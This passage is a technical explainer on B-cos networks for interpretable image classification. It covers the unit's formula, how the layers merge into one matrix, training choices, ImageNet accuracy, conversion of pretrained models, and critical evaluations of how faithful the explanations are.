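A B-cos network divides the logit among individual pixels, whereas a BagNet's heat map divides it only among patches. The B-cos network can also combine any pixels in the image. For any one image, the whole network gives the same result as multiplying the pixel values by a single matrix. This is nearly true of ordinary ReLU networks too, but during training the B-cos unit also pushes the matrix's coefficients towards resembling the object that the network recognises.

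The idea comes from an earlier design, the CoDA Net, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021) introduced in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*. Each unit calculates a new weight vector from its input, rescales it to a length of at most 1, then multiplies the input by these weights and adds up the products. Because the length is limited, the sum is large only if the weights point in nearly the same direction as the input. A small CoDA Net reached 93.8% on CIFAR-10, about 15 points more than Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's network. But training was slow, and the paper reported ImageNet results for only 100 of the 1,000 classes. *Optimising for Interpretability* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2021) made the units more efficient and moved to ImageNet by placing CoDA layers on top of a conventional network. The explanation of such a hybrid reaches only the conventional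 network's features, not the pixels.

### The B-cos transformation

For an input x and weights w, the weighted sum that an ordinary unit calculates equals

w·x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(x, w)

Here ‖x‖ is the length of the vector x, and cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between x and w. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) replaced this sum with

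B-cos(x; w) = ‖x‖ · |cos(x, w)|ᴮ · sgn(cos(x, w))

The last factor, sgn, is the sign of the cosine, so a negative cosine still gives a negative output. The length of w no longer appears, because the network scales every weight vector to length 1. The developer chooses the exponent B before training, and the usual value is 2. If ŵ stands for the scaled weights, the same formula becomes

B-cos(x; w) = |cos(x, w)|ᴮ⁻¹ · (ŵ·x)

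The unit therefore computes an ordinary weighted sum and shrinks it by a factor that depends on the angle. In a convolutional layer, x is the patch under the filter.

Suppose B is 2 and the input is (3, 4), which has length 5. A unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) points in the same direction as the input and outputs 5. A unit with weights (1, 0) has a weighted sum of 3 and a cosine of 0.6, so it outputs their product, 1.8. A unit with weights (0.8, −0.6) is at right angles to the input and outputs 0.

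A B-cos unit's output can never exceed the length of its input, and it reaches that limit only when the weights and the input are perfectly aligned. Unlike an ordinary unit, it can't use large weights to produce a large output for a poorly aligned input.

A higher B suppresses poorly aligned inputs more strongly. The output falls to half its maximum at an angle of 60° with B = 1, 45° with B = 2 and 21° with B = 10. Böhle and colleagues illustrate the effect with a single unit that separates a cluster of red points from another cluster. With B = 1, the best weights changed when the other cluster moved, because they marked the boundary between the two. With a large B, the best weights pointed at the red cluster for both positions of the other cluster. They call such weights "angular prototypes", since a point belongs to the class if it looks like the weight vector. Unlike a ProtoPNet prototype,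 an angular prototype is not tied to a patch from a training image.

Böhle and colleagues found that other researchers had tested an equivalent of this formula with B = 2 in 2018, but not as a way to make networks easier to interpret.

For any one input, the factor that depends on the angle is a fixed number. The unit with weights (1, 0) multiplied its input by 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0), so its output was 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 1.8. This property, called dynamic linearity, makes it possible to merge all the layers into one for that input.

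### Merging the layers into one matrix

A layer contains many units, and their adjusted weights form the rows of a matrix. If a₁ is the image x and aⱼ is the input to layer j, that layer multiplies aⱼ by a matrix W̃ⱼ(aⱼ). The output of a network with L layers is therefore

f(x) = W̃_L(a_L) … W̃₂(a₂) W̃₁(a₁) x = W(x) x

where W(x) is the product of all the layers' matrices. Each class has one row in W(x), with one coefficient for every input number.

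Suppose the input is again (3, 4) and the first layer has two units, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their cosines are 0.6 and 0.8, so their outputs are 1.8 and 3.2. The second layer has one unit, with weights (0.6, 0.8). Its weighted sum is 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 3.2 = 3.64 and its cosine is 0.991, so its output is 3.61. Multiplying the adjusted weights of the two layers gives W(x) = (0.357, 0.635). The first input number contributes 0.357 × 3 = 1.07 and the second 0.635 × 4 = 2.54, which add up to 3.61.

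The input (4, 3) changes all the cosines, and the matrix becomes (0.439, 0.439). W(x) therefore changes with the image and describes only how the network computed its output for that image. *SIC* (2025) points out that the matrix can be treated as fixed only for the one input being explained.

To make the contribution map for an image, a program likewise multiplies each input number by its coefficient for the class and adds up the results for each pixel. The map satisfies completeness because the contributions of all the pixels add up to the logit. The program gets the coefficients by running the network once forwards and once backwards, treating the factors that depend on the angle as constants on the way back, so it does not have to write out the layers' matrices.

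The same procedure can explain any unit inside the network. In a B-cos DenseNet-121, Böhle and colleagues found combinations of units that responded to bicycle wheels, red beaks or faces with headgear, even when the colour, size and pose varied. A user can find out why one class scored higher than another by subtracting one class's contribution map from the other's, as with a BagNet.

### How the coloured pictures are made

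B-cos papers usually show a picture that resembles a cut-out of the recognised object. Its colours come from the coefficients in W(x), not from the photograph. The coefficients can give colours because the network receives six numbers for each pixel instead of three: the red, green and blue values, each from 0 to 1, and 1 minus each value.

CoDA Nets introduced this encoding to prevent a bias towards bright pixels. A black pixel encoded as three numbers is (0, 0, 0), so it contributes nothing whatever its coefficients are. The six-number encoding makes it (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), and the numbers for every pixel add up to 3.

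The encoding also gives every colour its own direction. Alignment affects only the direction of the coefficients, so the direction alone must identify the colour. A nearly black pixel (0.001, 0, 0) and a bright red one (1, 0, 0) point the same way when encoded with three numbers, but are about 48° apart when encoded with six.

Böhle and colleagues turn one row of W(x) into a picture in three steps:

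1. They keep only the pixels whose total contribution to the class is positive.
2. For each colour, they scale the two coefficients so that they add up to 1. If the coefficients for red and for 1 minus red are 0.03 and 0.01, they become 0.75 and 0.25, and the pixel gets a red value of 0.75.
3. They make pixels with longer coefficient vectors more opaque. The 0.1% with the longest vectors are fully opaque.

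The picture is less complete than the contribution map because it leaves out every pixel that counted against the class. Its opacity shows the size of the coefficients, not how much each pixel contributed.

### Why training aligns the weights with the object

Training makes W(x) resemble patterns in the input image, which dynamic linearity alone would not do. Böhle and colleagues attribute this resemblance to the limit on each unit's output.

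B-cos networks use binary cross-entropy as their training loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Each logit becomes its own probability, and the probabilities don't have to add up to 1. The loss falls when the logit of the correct class rises or the other logits fall. A loss based on softmax would depend only on the differences between logits, so the network could reduce it without making the correct logit large.

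A B-cos unit can increase its output for a given input only by turning its weights towards that input. To produce high logits for many goldfinch photographs, training has to turn the weights of every layer towards patterns that those photographs share and photographs of other classes lack. Böhle and colleagues saw this effect in CoDA Nets trained on noisy images of handwritten digits. The coefficients reproduced the strokes of the digit but not the noise, which was unrelated to the class.

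The argument shows only which way training pushes the weights. No useful network reaches the limit in every unit, because all the units in a layer would then need the same weights.

The pressure on the units to align also fades once the logits are large enough to make the loss small. Dividing the network's output by a constant prevents this, because the units must then align better to reach the same probability. In a CoDA Net, raising this constant from 10 to 1,000 improved the explanations and lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 93.6% to 93.2%.

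A higher B has a similar effect, since it reduces the output of poorly aligned units. Böhle and colleagues trained networks with nine convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 using different values of B. Accuracy was 93.5% with B = 1, peaked at 93.8% with B = 1.25, and fell to 93.2% with B = 2 and 92.4% with B = 2.5. As B increased, the pictures looked more like the horses and cars in the photographs, and scores in the grid pointing game rose. B = 2 is therefore a compromise between accuracy and clarity.

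In these simple networks, the signal shrinks at every layer because most cosines are well below 1. With B = 2, Böhle and colleagues had to multiply each layer's output by about 89 and divide the final output by about 63,000. These constant factors become part of W(x) and don't affect completeness.

A further adjustment encourages the network to look for evidence for the correct class instead of evidence against the others. Before converting a logit to a probability, Böhle and colleagues add a fixed constant, the logarithm of 1/(C − 1) for C classes. For ImageNet this is −6.9, so a class with a logit of zero gets a probability of 0.1%. Logits near zero for the wrong classes therefore add little to the loss, but the correct class needs a logit of 11.5 to reach a probability of 99%. Because the constant is the same for every class, it doesn't change which class scores highest.

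On ImageNet, networks with normalisation layers still tended to rely on negative evidence. Böhle and colleagues therefore also raised the target probability for each wrong class from 0 to 0.1%, which the network outputs exactly when the logit is zero.

### Fitting in the other parts of a modern network

The 2022 version of B-cos removed all other non-linear operations, including the normalisation layers that make deep networks easier to train. The 2023 version restored most of these operations. Each one has to multiply its input by weights that may depend on that input, without adding a separate term.

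**Activation functions.** An ordinary network needs a function such as ReLU between its layers, because a stack of linear layers is no more powerful than one. With B above 1, the B-cos transformation is already non-linear, and most of the 2023 networks have no activation function. Some use MaxOut, which calculates two B-cos units and passes on the larger output. The matrix row for that position is the row of the unit with the larger output. A network with MaxOut and B = 1 is piecewise linear, like an ordinary ReLU network, so Böhle and colleagues could use it as a baseline for higher values of B.

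A normalisation layer subtracts the mean of a group of numbers, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. The division depends on the input, but for any one image it is multiplication by a known number. Subtracting the mean is linear if the mean comes from the same image. For example, the mean of 5 and 1 is 3, and 5 − 3 equals 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1.

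The learned constant, called a bias, would turn the output into W(x)x + b(x). Since b(x) belongs to no pixel, the contributions would no longer add up to the logit. Böhle and colleagues removed all such constants from their convolutional networks after finding that in some networks they accounted for most of the winning class's lead. They also dropped the mean subtraction from batch normalisation, because once the network is in use, the mean is a constant stored during training.

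Normalisation can amplify a weak signal, which removes the limit on the output and so weakens the explanation of why the weights align. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) point out that batch normalisation also cancels any change in the length of the weights, so fixing that length at 1 makes no difference in a layer followed by batch normalisation. They got good explanations without the fixed length. In such networks the alignment must come mainly from the cosine factor. Batch normalisation rescales the outputs for well-aligned and poorly aligned patches by the same amount, so it preserves the gap that the cosine factor creates between them.

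**Attention.** In a vision transformer, the vector for each patch is called a token. An attention layer linearly transforms the tokens, then replaces each one with a weighted mixture of them all. The mixing weights depend on the image, but they are fixed numbers for any given image, so the layer already multiplies its input by a matrix. Böhle and colleagues replaced only the layer's final linear step with a B-cos transformation, because leaving the other linear steps unchanged worked best. W(x) includes the mixing weights but doesn't explain how the network arrived at them.

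Transformers also add a learned vector to each token to mark its position. These vectors are constants, and their contribution to the logit doesn't belong to any pixel. The pixel contributions in a B-cos transformer therefore don't add up to the whole logit, although they are guaranteed to in the convolutional B-cos networks. Böhle and colleagues report that this did not make the transformer's explanations any harder to interpret.

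### Accuracy on ImageNet

Unlike BagNets, B-cos networks can use the standard architectures almost unchanged. The table gives the accuracies that Böhle and colleagues reported in their 2023 paper, which appeared in a journal in 2024. The last column compares each network with an ordinary one of the same architecture. An epoch is one pass through the training photographs.

| Architecture | Epochs | B-cos accuracy (%) | Difference (points) |
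|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90 | 75.9 | −0.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 90 | 76.6 | −1.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 90 | 73.6 | −0.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 600 | 79.5 | −1.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 600 | 80.2 | −2.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 600 | 77.5 | −5.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 600 | 79.7 | −4.4 |
| ViT-Tiny | 90 | 60.0 | −10.3 |
| ViT-Small | 90 | 69.2 | −5.2 |
| ViT-Base | 90 | 74.4 | −0.9 |
| ViT-Large | 90 | 75.1 | −0.7 |

B-cos ResNets and DenseNets were only slightly less accurate than the ordinary versions, and B-cos ResNet-50 was nearly 15 points more accurate than BagNet-33. The longer training made the B-cos ResNets more accurate but widened their gap to the ordinary ones. Of the convolutional networks in the table, ConvNeXt is the most modern and lost the most accuracy. Böhle and colleagues expect the gap to shrink with more tuning, since the training procedure had been optimised for the ordinary ConvNeXt.

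Small vision transformers (ViTs) lost far more accuracy than large ones. Putting four convolutional layers in front of the transformer reduced the loss to 5.3 points for the smallest size and 1.2 for the next, and the two largest then did about as well as their ordinary counterparts.

Böhle and colleagues also trained ordinary convolutional networks without biases. The B-cos versions were about as accurate as these networks or better, by as much as 6.2 points for ResNet-101. This suggests that much of the B-cos networks' loss in accuracy comes from the missing biases rather than the new unit. However, removing the biases greatly reduced the accuracy of some ordinary networks. ResNet-101 lost about seven points, while ResNet-34 lost only about one. The comparison in the table is more useful for choosing between a B-cos network and an ordinary one, because an ordinary network can keep its biases.

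### Converting a trained network

Training from scratch is expensive, especially for large models. Arya and colleagues noticed that an ordinary network is already close to a B-cos network with B = 1 and biases, and developed a way to convert one into the other. Some of the changes leave the network's answers exactly as they were:

- **Colour encoding:** ordinary networks subtract the average colour from each pixel before the first layer. If the adjusted red value is r′, the adjusted value of 1 minus red is −r′. The program can therefore split each first-layer weight w into w/2 for red and −w/2 for 1 minus red, and the sum stays the same.
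- **Activation function:** ReLU stays in place, because it is a MaxOut in which one of the two units has only zero weights.
- **Weight length:** the weights keep the lengths they had, since scaling them to 1 would disrupt what the network has learned.

Arya and colleagues then set B to 2 and all the biases to zero. This does change the network's outputs, so they trained it further to recover its accuracy. Making the changes gradually brought little benefit. With ResNet-18, removing the biases had almost no effect on accuracy (71.5%, against 71.2% with biases) but raised the score in the grid pointing game from 47.2% to 87.6%.

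The conversion brings back part of the problem that the six-number encoding solved. Subtracting the average colour sets a pixel of exactly that colour to zero in all six channels, so it can't contribute to the logit, just as a black pixel can't under the usual encoding.

The table compares the ordinary network before conversion, a B-cos network trained from scratch for 90 epochs and the converted network. The last column shows how many epochs the converted network needed to match the one trained from scratch.

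| Architecture | Ordinary (%) | B-cos from scratch (%) | Converted (%) | Epochs to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 68.7 | 71.5 | 29 |
| ResNet-50, original weights | 76.1 | 75.9 | 76.5 | 46 |
| ResNet-50, improved weights | 80.9 | 75.9 | 77.3 | 10 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.6 | 76.3 | 18 |
| ViT-Tiny | 70.3 | 60.0 | 69.3 | 10 |
| ViT-Small | 74.4 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 10 |
| ViT-Large | 75.8 | 75.1 | 75.5 | 66 |

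Conversion removed most of the accuracy penalty for small transformers. Across the twelve networks that Arya and colleagues tested, the converted versions were on average 2.5 percentage points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch, and five were more accurate than the ordinary networks they came from. Some of the gain over the ordinary networks may come from the converted networks' extra training.

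Arya and colleagues report that conversion was on average 5.2 times faster than training from scratch. This average excludes the time spent on the original training and covers only ten of the twelve networks, because the other two never matched the accuracy of training from scratch. Conversion doesn't always give the most accurate B-cos network. The ResNet-50 with improved weights lost 3.6 points of accuracy in conversion, ending at 77.3%, while Böhle and colleagues had reached 79.5% by training a B-cos ResNet-50 from scratch for 600 epochs.

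The method is most useful for models that few people could afford to retrain. Arya and colleagues converted a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by training a new image network to reproduce the original network's output. The converted model can explain why an image matches any given phrase, such as "A photo of a cow." It came closer to the original CLIP's accuracy than a simpler method that fitted one linear layer on top of an existing B-cos network.

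Explanations of the converted CLIP's actual output were spread widely over the image. To get sharper ones, Arya and colleagues gave more weight to the parts of the image whose features best matched the text. The sharper explanations are exact for this reweighted score, which differs from the model's actual output.

### Beyond image classification

Since 2025, researchers have applied the method to language models and graph networks. In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) converted BERT and two related language models with B = 1.5. The converted BERT lost about 1% in accuracy or less on news topics and hate speech, but 4.21% on film reviews. In *B-cos GNNs*, Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) built B-cos networks for graphs, such as molecules. The networks' F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms and missed cases) was 0.72 instead of 0.80 on one chemical dataset, but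 0.93 instead of 0.86 on handwritten digits converted to graphs.

*Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) uses the B-cos transformation in text-to-image models. *FaCT* (2025) uses dynamic linearity to calculate how much learned concepts contribute to each logit.

Böhle and colleagues noticed a grid-like pattern in the explanations of B-cos ResNets and attributed it to the layers that downsample the feature maps. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) tests variants designed to avoid such artefacts in explanations of medical images, where a doctor could mistake a pattern produced by the network for a sign of disease.

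## What a B-cos explanation leaves out, and how it has been tested

For any one image, the output of a B-cos network without biases equals the matrix W(x) multiplied by the image. This does not guarantee that W(x) shows what the output depends on, even for a single unit.

The exact sum also isn't unique to B-cos. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that a ReLU network without biases has one too. Their CIFAR-10 network with B = 1 also had an exact summary, but its pictures were less clear than those of the networks with a higher B.

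### One unit with several exact explanations

The earlier example unit, with B = 2 and weights (1, 0), outputs 1.8 for the input (3, 4). The cosine between the input and the weights is 0.6, so the coefficients are (0.6, 0) and the two numbers in the input contribute 1.8 and 0. A reader would conclude that the second number doesn't matter.

If the second number becomes 0, however, the input points in the same direction as the weights. The cosine rises to 1 and the output to 3. The second number had therefore lowered the output by 1.2. For a positive first number, the unit's formula is

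f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² / √(x₁² + x₂²)

and the second number affects the result through the length of the input. The B-cos explanation misses this effect because it treats the factor 0.6 as given, although the second number helped to determine it.

Multiplying each input by the slope of the output gives a different explanation. With r = √(x₁² + x₂²) = 5, the slopes are

∂f/∂x₁ = 2x₁/r − x₁³/r³ = 0.984

∂f/∂x₂ = −x₁²x₂/r³ = −0.288

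and the products are 2.952 and −1.152, which also add up to 1.8. They must do so, because doubling both inputs doubles the output, and for any smooth function with this property the products of input and slope add up to the output. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives the same two numbers, since the slopes don't change along the line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values with that baseline give a third answer.

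| Explanation | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos contributions | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Input times slope, or integrated gradients | 2.952 | −1.152 | 1.8 |
| Shapley values | 2.4 | −0.6 | 1.8 |

All of these explanations satisfy completeness, so completeness can't determine which is right. The B-cos contributions show how much of the sum came through each input, given the coefficients the unit applied. The other explanations also count each input's effect on those coefficients.

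The difference matters when predicting how a change in the input would affect the output. Raising the first number from 3 to 3.1 raises the output by 0.099. The slope predicts a rise of 0.098, but the B-cos coefficient predicts only 0.06. The coefficients of a ReLU network are its slopes, because they stay the same until a unit switches on or off. A ReLU network's matrix therefore correctly predicts the effect of a small change, but the matrix of a B-cos network with B above 1 generally doesn't.

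The six-number colour encoding limits this effect in the first layer, because no pixel can be all zeros. A pixel's six numbers have a length of at least 1.22, for mid-grey, and at most 1.73, for colours such as black and white. The effect can still be large. For example, a filter might cover 3 by 3 black pixels and have non-zero weights only for the one in the centre. If the other eight pixels change to mid-grey, they still contribute nothing, but the unit's output rises by 34%. Trained filters usually spread their weights more widely, so this example is not typical.

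Explanations of attention layers have a similar gap. Suppose a layer mixes two tokens with values of 10 and 0 and gives the second token 90% of the weight. The second token contributes nothing to the output of 1, but removing it would raise the output to 10.

### Axioms for a matrix that is held fixed

*SIC* argues in its appendix that B-cos explanations satisfy six axioms from Sundararajan and colleagues, including completeness, sensitivity and dummy, and are therefore faithful. The argument treats W(x) as "effectively fixed" for the image being explained. Completeness holds without this assumption, but some of the other proofs depend on it.

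The proof of sensitivity assumes that changing one input leaves the contributions of all the others the same, so any change in the output must appear in the contribution of the input that changed. The unit above is a counterexample. When its second input goes from 4 to 0, the output rises from 1.8 to 3, but the second input's contribution is zero both times, and the whole change appears in the first input's contribution.

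Another axiom, implementation invariance, requires two networks that always give the same output to have the same explanation. The proof in *SIC* assumes that if W₁(x)x equals W₂(x)x for every x, then W₁ and W₂ must be equal. This is true of fixed matrices but not of matrices that change with x. For example, the unit's B-cos coefficients and its slopes are different functions of the input, yet multiplying either by the input always gives the unit's output. The proof therefore doesn't rule out two B-cos networks with identical outputs having different explanations, though this example doesn't show that such networks exist.

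If W(x) is held fixed, the argument is about a linear function that agrees with the network on one image. The same argument would work for a ReLU network without biases, so it is no reason to prefer B-cos.

Groß and colleagues point out that a B-cos unit gives a high output only if its weights align with its input, so the coefficients for an image give some information about which patterns the network matched. The coefficients of a ReLU network generally can't be read this way. This is a good reason to expect clearer pictures from B-cos, but tests are needed to find out whether a trained network's pictures also correctly show what matters.

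### The grid pointing game

Böhle and colleagues tested faithfulness with the grid pointing game. For each network, they built 500 grids of 3 by 3 ImageNet photographs from the images that the network had classified correctly with the most confidence. The score is the share of a class's positive attribution that falls on the photograph of that class, so a map that spread attribution evenly over the grid would score 11.1%.

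They first smoothed the maps by averaging over squares of 15 by 15 pixels, so that neighbouring positive and negative values could cancel out. They did not smooth GradCAM's maps, which are already coarse.

Vision transformers needed a different version of the test, because attention connects all parts of an image and a grid of unrelated photographs is very unlike their training data. Böhle and colleagues used 2 by 2 grids and applied the transformer separately to overlapping windows, each the size of one photograph. A map spread evenly over the grid would score 25%. The table compares the B-cos contribution map with integrated gradients, which were applied both to the same B-cos network and to an ordinary network of the same architecture.

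| Architecture | Grid | B-cos map (%) | Integrated gradients, B-cos network (%) | Integrated gradients, ordinary network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 90 epochs | 3 by 3 | 90.2 | 57.5 | 26.9 |
| ResNet-50, 600 epochs | 3 by 3 | 86.2 | 45.2 | 27.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 3 by 3 | 92.1 | 50.9 | 23.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 3 by 3 | 69.6 | 31.9 | 23.1 |
| ViT-Base | 2 by 2 | 74.6 | 55.2 | 42.1 |
| ViT-Base with four convolutional layers in front | 2 by 2 | 86.5 | 57.9 | 42.0 |

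For the ResNet-50 trained for 90 epochs, the B-cos map scored 32.7 points higher than integrated gradients on the same network. Most other post-hoc methods also did better on B-cos networks than on ordinary ones, so B-cos training apparently changes the network itself as well as how it is explained. GradCAM also did well, but it explains only the last part of a network.

More accurate networks did not always have better maps. Training ResNet-50 for 600 epochs instead of 90 raised its accuracy by 3.6 points but lowered its localisation score by 4. ConvNeXt-Tiny was more accurate than the 90-epoch ResNet-50, but its localisation score was about 20 points lower.

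The transformers' scores aren't comparable with the others, because the chance level is different and the task is probably easier. Four of the nine windows on a 2 by 2 grid each contain exactly one photograph, so within those windows the network can't mix information from different photographs.

Localisation is only indirect evidence of faithfulness. A separate program that recognised the nine objects and coloured in the right photograph for each class would score 100%, even though its map would be unrelated to the classifier's computation. A faithful map can also lose points if the classifier uses evidence from a neighbouring photograph. Böhle and colleagues recognise this problem, and when they counted only the 11,300 or so pixels that contributed most, about 2.5% of the grid, the scores rose. The strongest evidence was therefore usually in the right place, and weaker contributions from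 elsewhere may have been real.

The comparison with integrated gradients may also favour the B-cos map because the map omits indirect effects. Suppose features from one photograph reduce a cosine in a later layer and so affect the output for another photograph's class. Integrated gradients includes this effect and can score lower as a result, while the B-cos map shows only the contributions that remain after the reduction. This could account for part of the B-cos map's lead, though the published scores don't show how much.

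### Biases that the map omits or makes hard to see

Böhle and colleagues found several faults in B-cos explanations, the most serious of which was due to biases. Suppose two classes have logits of 5.0 and 4.0, of which 1.2 and 0.3 come from biases. The pixels contribute the remaining 3.8 and 3.7. Biases therefore account for 0.9 of the first class's lead of 1.0, but neither contribution map shows this.

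To find out how often this happens, Böhle and colleagues trained small B-cos ResNets on CIFAR-10 with different normalisation layers and measured how much of the winning class's lead over the runner-up came from biases. Biases made up most of the lead with batch normalisation and with a variant that normalises each channel of each image separately. With layer normalisation, they did not seem decisive, and with a variant that normalises each position separately, they even seemed to favour the runner-up. Depending on the normalisation layer, the maps could therefore be nearly complete or omit the main reason for a network's answer.

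After Böhle and colleagues removed the biases, some networks learned to use the edges of the image in their place. In a B-cos ResNet-18, pixels along the top edge contributed strongly to every class, and the network then seems to have used features of the object to lower the logits of the wrong classes. The map correctly showed the large contributions from the edge, but these did not explain why the network chose one class over the others.

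For example, suppose there are three classes and the edge contributes 10 to each. The object contributes 1 to the correct class and −12 to each of the others, so the logits are 11, −2 and −2. In the map for the correct class, the edge looks important and the object almost irrelevant. Subtracting the average of the three maps removes the edge and raises the object's contribution to 8.7. Böhle and colleagues made the same correction to the real maps, and the objects became visible.

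They preferred to correct this fault in training, so they raised the target probability for the wrong classes. With the new target, even the uncorrected maps focused on the objects.

*SIC* reports a similar effect in a network with a B-cos backbone, where the corners of some images made negative contributions. The likely cause was a badly chosen scaling constant, since retraining with a larger one helped. Such effects can evidently recur in new designs built on B-cos layers, but developers can detect this one because it appears in the map.

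In vision transformers, the map still leaves out the part of the logit that comes from the position vectors. Leaving it out may not make the explanations harder to interpret, but that doesn't show how large the missing part is. A program could calculate it for any image by applying the network's matrix to the position vectors, and show the total beside the map. Böhle and colleagues suggest looking for transformers that don't need these vectors.

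Transformer explanations also depend on how the network first processes the image. When Böhle and colleagues moved one photograph diagonally by up to four pixels, the explanations were generally consistent, but they were more stable when the transformer had convolutional layers in front. One photograph is too little evidence to say how common the instability is.

### Grid patterns in chest X-rays

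A map can also contain patterns that come from the network's layers rather than from the image. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Anti-Aliased B-cos Networks* (Kleinmann, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2025) examines the grid pattern that appears in many B-cos explanations. The work is not fully independent, since Keuper is also affiliated with the institute where researchers developed B-cos.

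The pattern comes from layers that shrink the grid by moving their filters two positions at a time. These layers sample too sparsely to represent the finest details, which appear instead as false, coarser patterns (aliasing). They also treat neighbouring positions unequally. For example, with filters three positions wide, every second position along a row lies under two filters and the others under only one. W(x) includes these layers, so the pattern appears in the map.

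The pattern therefore correctly records the network's arithmetic, and hiding it in the picture would make the explanation less exact. Kleinmann and colleagues instead changed the network so that each such layer moves its filters one position at a time, smooths the result and then shrinks it. They tested smoothing with BlurPool, which averages neighbouring positions, and with ASAP, which removes the finest details by filtering out high frequencies.

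They converted ResNet-50 networks with much the same method as Arya and colleagues and trained them to detect pneumonia, using 26,684 chest X-rays in which experts had drawn boxes around the affected regions. They measured localisation in two ways. The first is the share of the map's positive attribution that falls inside a box. For the second, they kept only the pixels with at least half the map's highest value, then divided the area where these pixels and the boxes overlap by the total area they cover together. They averaged the results over 15 training runs.

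| Network | Map | Attribution inside a box (%) | Overlap with the boxes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | GradCAM | 16.3 | 4.4 |
| B-cos | B-cos contributions | 24.1 | 4.7 |
| B-cos | GradCAM | 17.6 | 17.3 |
| B-cos with BlurPool | B-cos contributions | 20.1 | 10.6 |
| B-cos with BlurPool | GradCAM | 14.8 | 15.7 |
| B-cos with ASAP | B-cos contributions | 21.1 | 9.6 |
| B-cos with ASAP | GradCAM | 15.2 | 22.9 |

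Smoothing the layers at least doubled the maps' overlap with the boxes, but less of the attribution fell inside them. The overlap measure favours broad, smooth maps, because a detailed map has only a few pixels above half its maximum. This is probably also why GradCAM's coarse maps overlapped the boxes more than the exact B-cos maps did. The rise in overlap is therefore weak evidence that the smoothed networks use more relevant parts of the image.

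Kleinmann and colleagues conclude that B-cos explanations outperform GradCAM and similar methods. In their table, B-cos explanations do better on the share of attribution inside a box, but not on the overlap. The results also depend on the architecture. With a B-cos ConvNeXt-Base, multiplying the input by the slope put 21.9% of the attribution inside a box, compared with 18.6% for the B-cos contributions. With ResNet-50, the B-cos contributions put 24.1% inside, compared with 16.1% for multiplying the input by the slope.

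The first version of the paper reported that smoothing with a filter related to ASAP always gave the highest localisation scores. The later results are less favourable, and they also show that smoothing lowers accuracy on some tasks. On a second collection, of 15,000 X-rays with 14 kinds of abnormality, both kinds of smoothing lowered the mean average precision from 53.5% to about 48%. This score measures how well the network ranks images for each disease. For pneumonia, accuracy fell by only 1.3 points with BlurPool and 0.6 with ASAP.

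None of these scores measures faithfulness directly, because a faithful map would score badly if the network relied on a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. The study is more useful for showing that an exact map can mislead viewers, and that fixing this may require a different network.

### Deletion tests and manipulation

Deletion tests show more directly what the output depends on. *SIC* reports such tests for an ordinary B-cos ResNet-50 on the computer-generated images of FunnyBirds. One test removes each body part separately and compares the effect on the output with the importance the explanation assigns to that part. The B-cos network scored 0.69, where 1 means perfect agreement. It scored higher on two easier tests, with 0.88 for keeping the same answer when only the parts marked as important remain and 0.94 for changing its answer when those parts are removed.

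The explanation therefore identified the important parts fairly well but often ranked them wrongly. Some of the disagreement may come from the scoring, which adds up the attribution within each part without correcting for the part's size, so a large tail can outrank a small eye. *SIC* also describes the scored maps as the opacity channel of the coloured pictures. In a B-cos picture, opacity shows the size of the coefficients, so if this description also applies to the ordinary B-cos network, the test did not use the contributions that add up to the logit.

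Wang and colleagues ran deletion tests on B-cos language models and compared the B-cos explanations with those from six post-hoc methods. When they masked the words that the B-cos explanation ranked highest, the probability of the predicted class fell by an average of 60 to 75 percentage points, depending on the dataset. When they kept only the highest-ranked words, the probability rose by 1 to 5 points, so those words were nearly sufficient for the prediction.

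Masking words disrupts these models less than painting over pixels disrupts an image classifier, because BERT first learned by filling in masked words. The results are good evidence for B-cos explanations of text, but they don't carry over directly to images, where the converted networks have a different architecture and usually a higher B.

There is less evidence on deliberate manipulation. Baniecki and Biecek object that nobody has comprehensively verified whether self-explaining models resist manipulation, as people expect them to. Their attacks targeted prototype networks, so the results don't show whether B-cos explanations are easy to manipulate.

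Completeness gives B-cos networks some protection, because an attacker who changes a logit must also change the total of its contribution map. But the change doesn't have to appear at the pixels the attacker altered. In the unit with weights (1, 0), an attacker who controls only the second number can lower the output from 3 to 1.8, or almost to zero with a large enough value. The map would show a smaller contribution from the first number, while the second number's contribution would stay at zero. To find out whether small changes to a photograph can do the same in a trained network, an experimenter would have to search for changes that alter the answer while keeping the contributions of the altered pixels small.

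## Networks that combine prototypes or concepts with B-cos layers

The last step of a prototype network is easy to follow, but the box on the photograph may not mark the pixels that produced the similarity score. B-cos networks produce exact contribution maps, but each map applies to only one image, so a user can't look up what the network has learned to recognise in general. Three designs from 2025 combine the two approaches.

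A contribution map can explain any unit of a B-cos network. If a unit calculates the similarity between an image and a stored example, its contribution map can show where the match is, so there is no need to enlarge a 7 by 7 similarity map.

### Whole training images as prototypes

*SIC* comes from the research group that had proved that ProtoPNet's enlarged maps can mark the wrong pixels. It compares whole images instead of patches. Each class has three support vectors, and each support vector comes from one training image. The network classifies a new image in three steps:

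1. A B-cos backbone and one further layer turn the image into a vector f of 128 numbers, and a ReLU sets the negative ones to zero.
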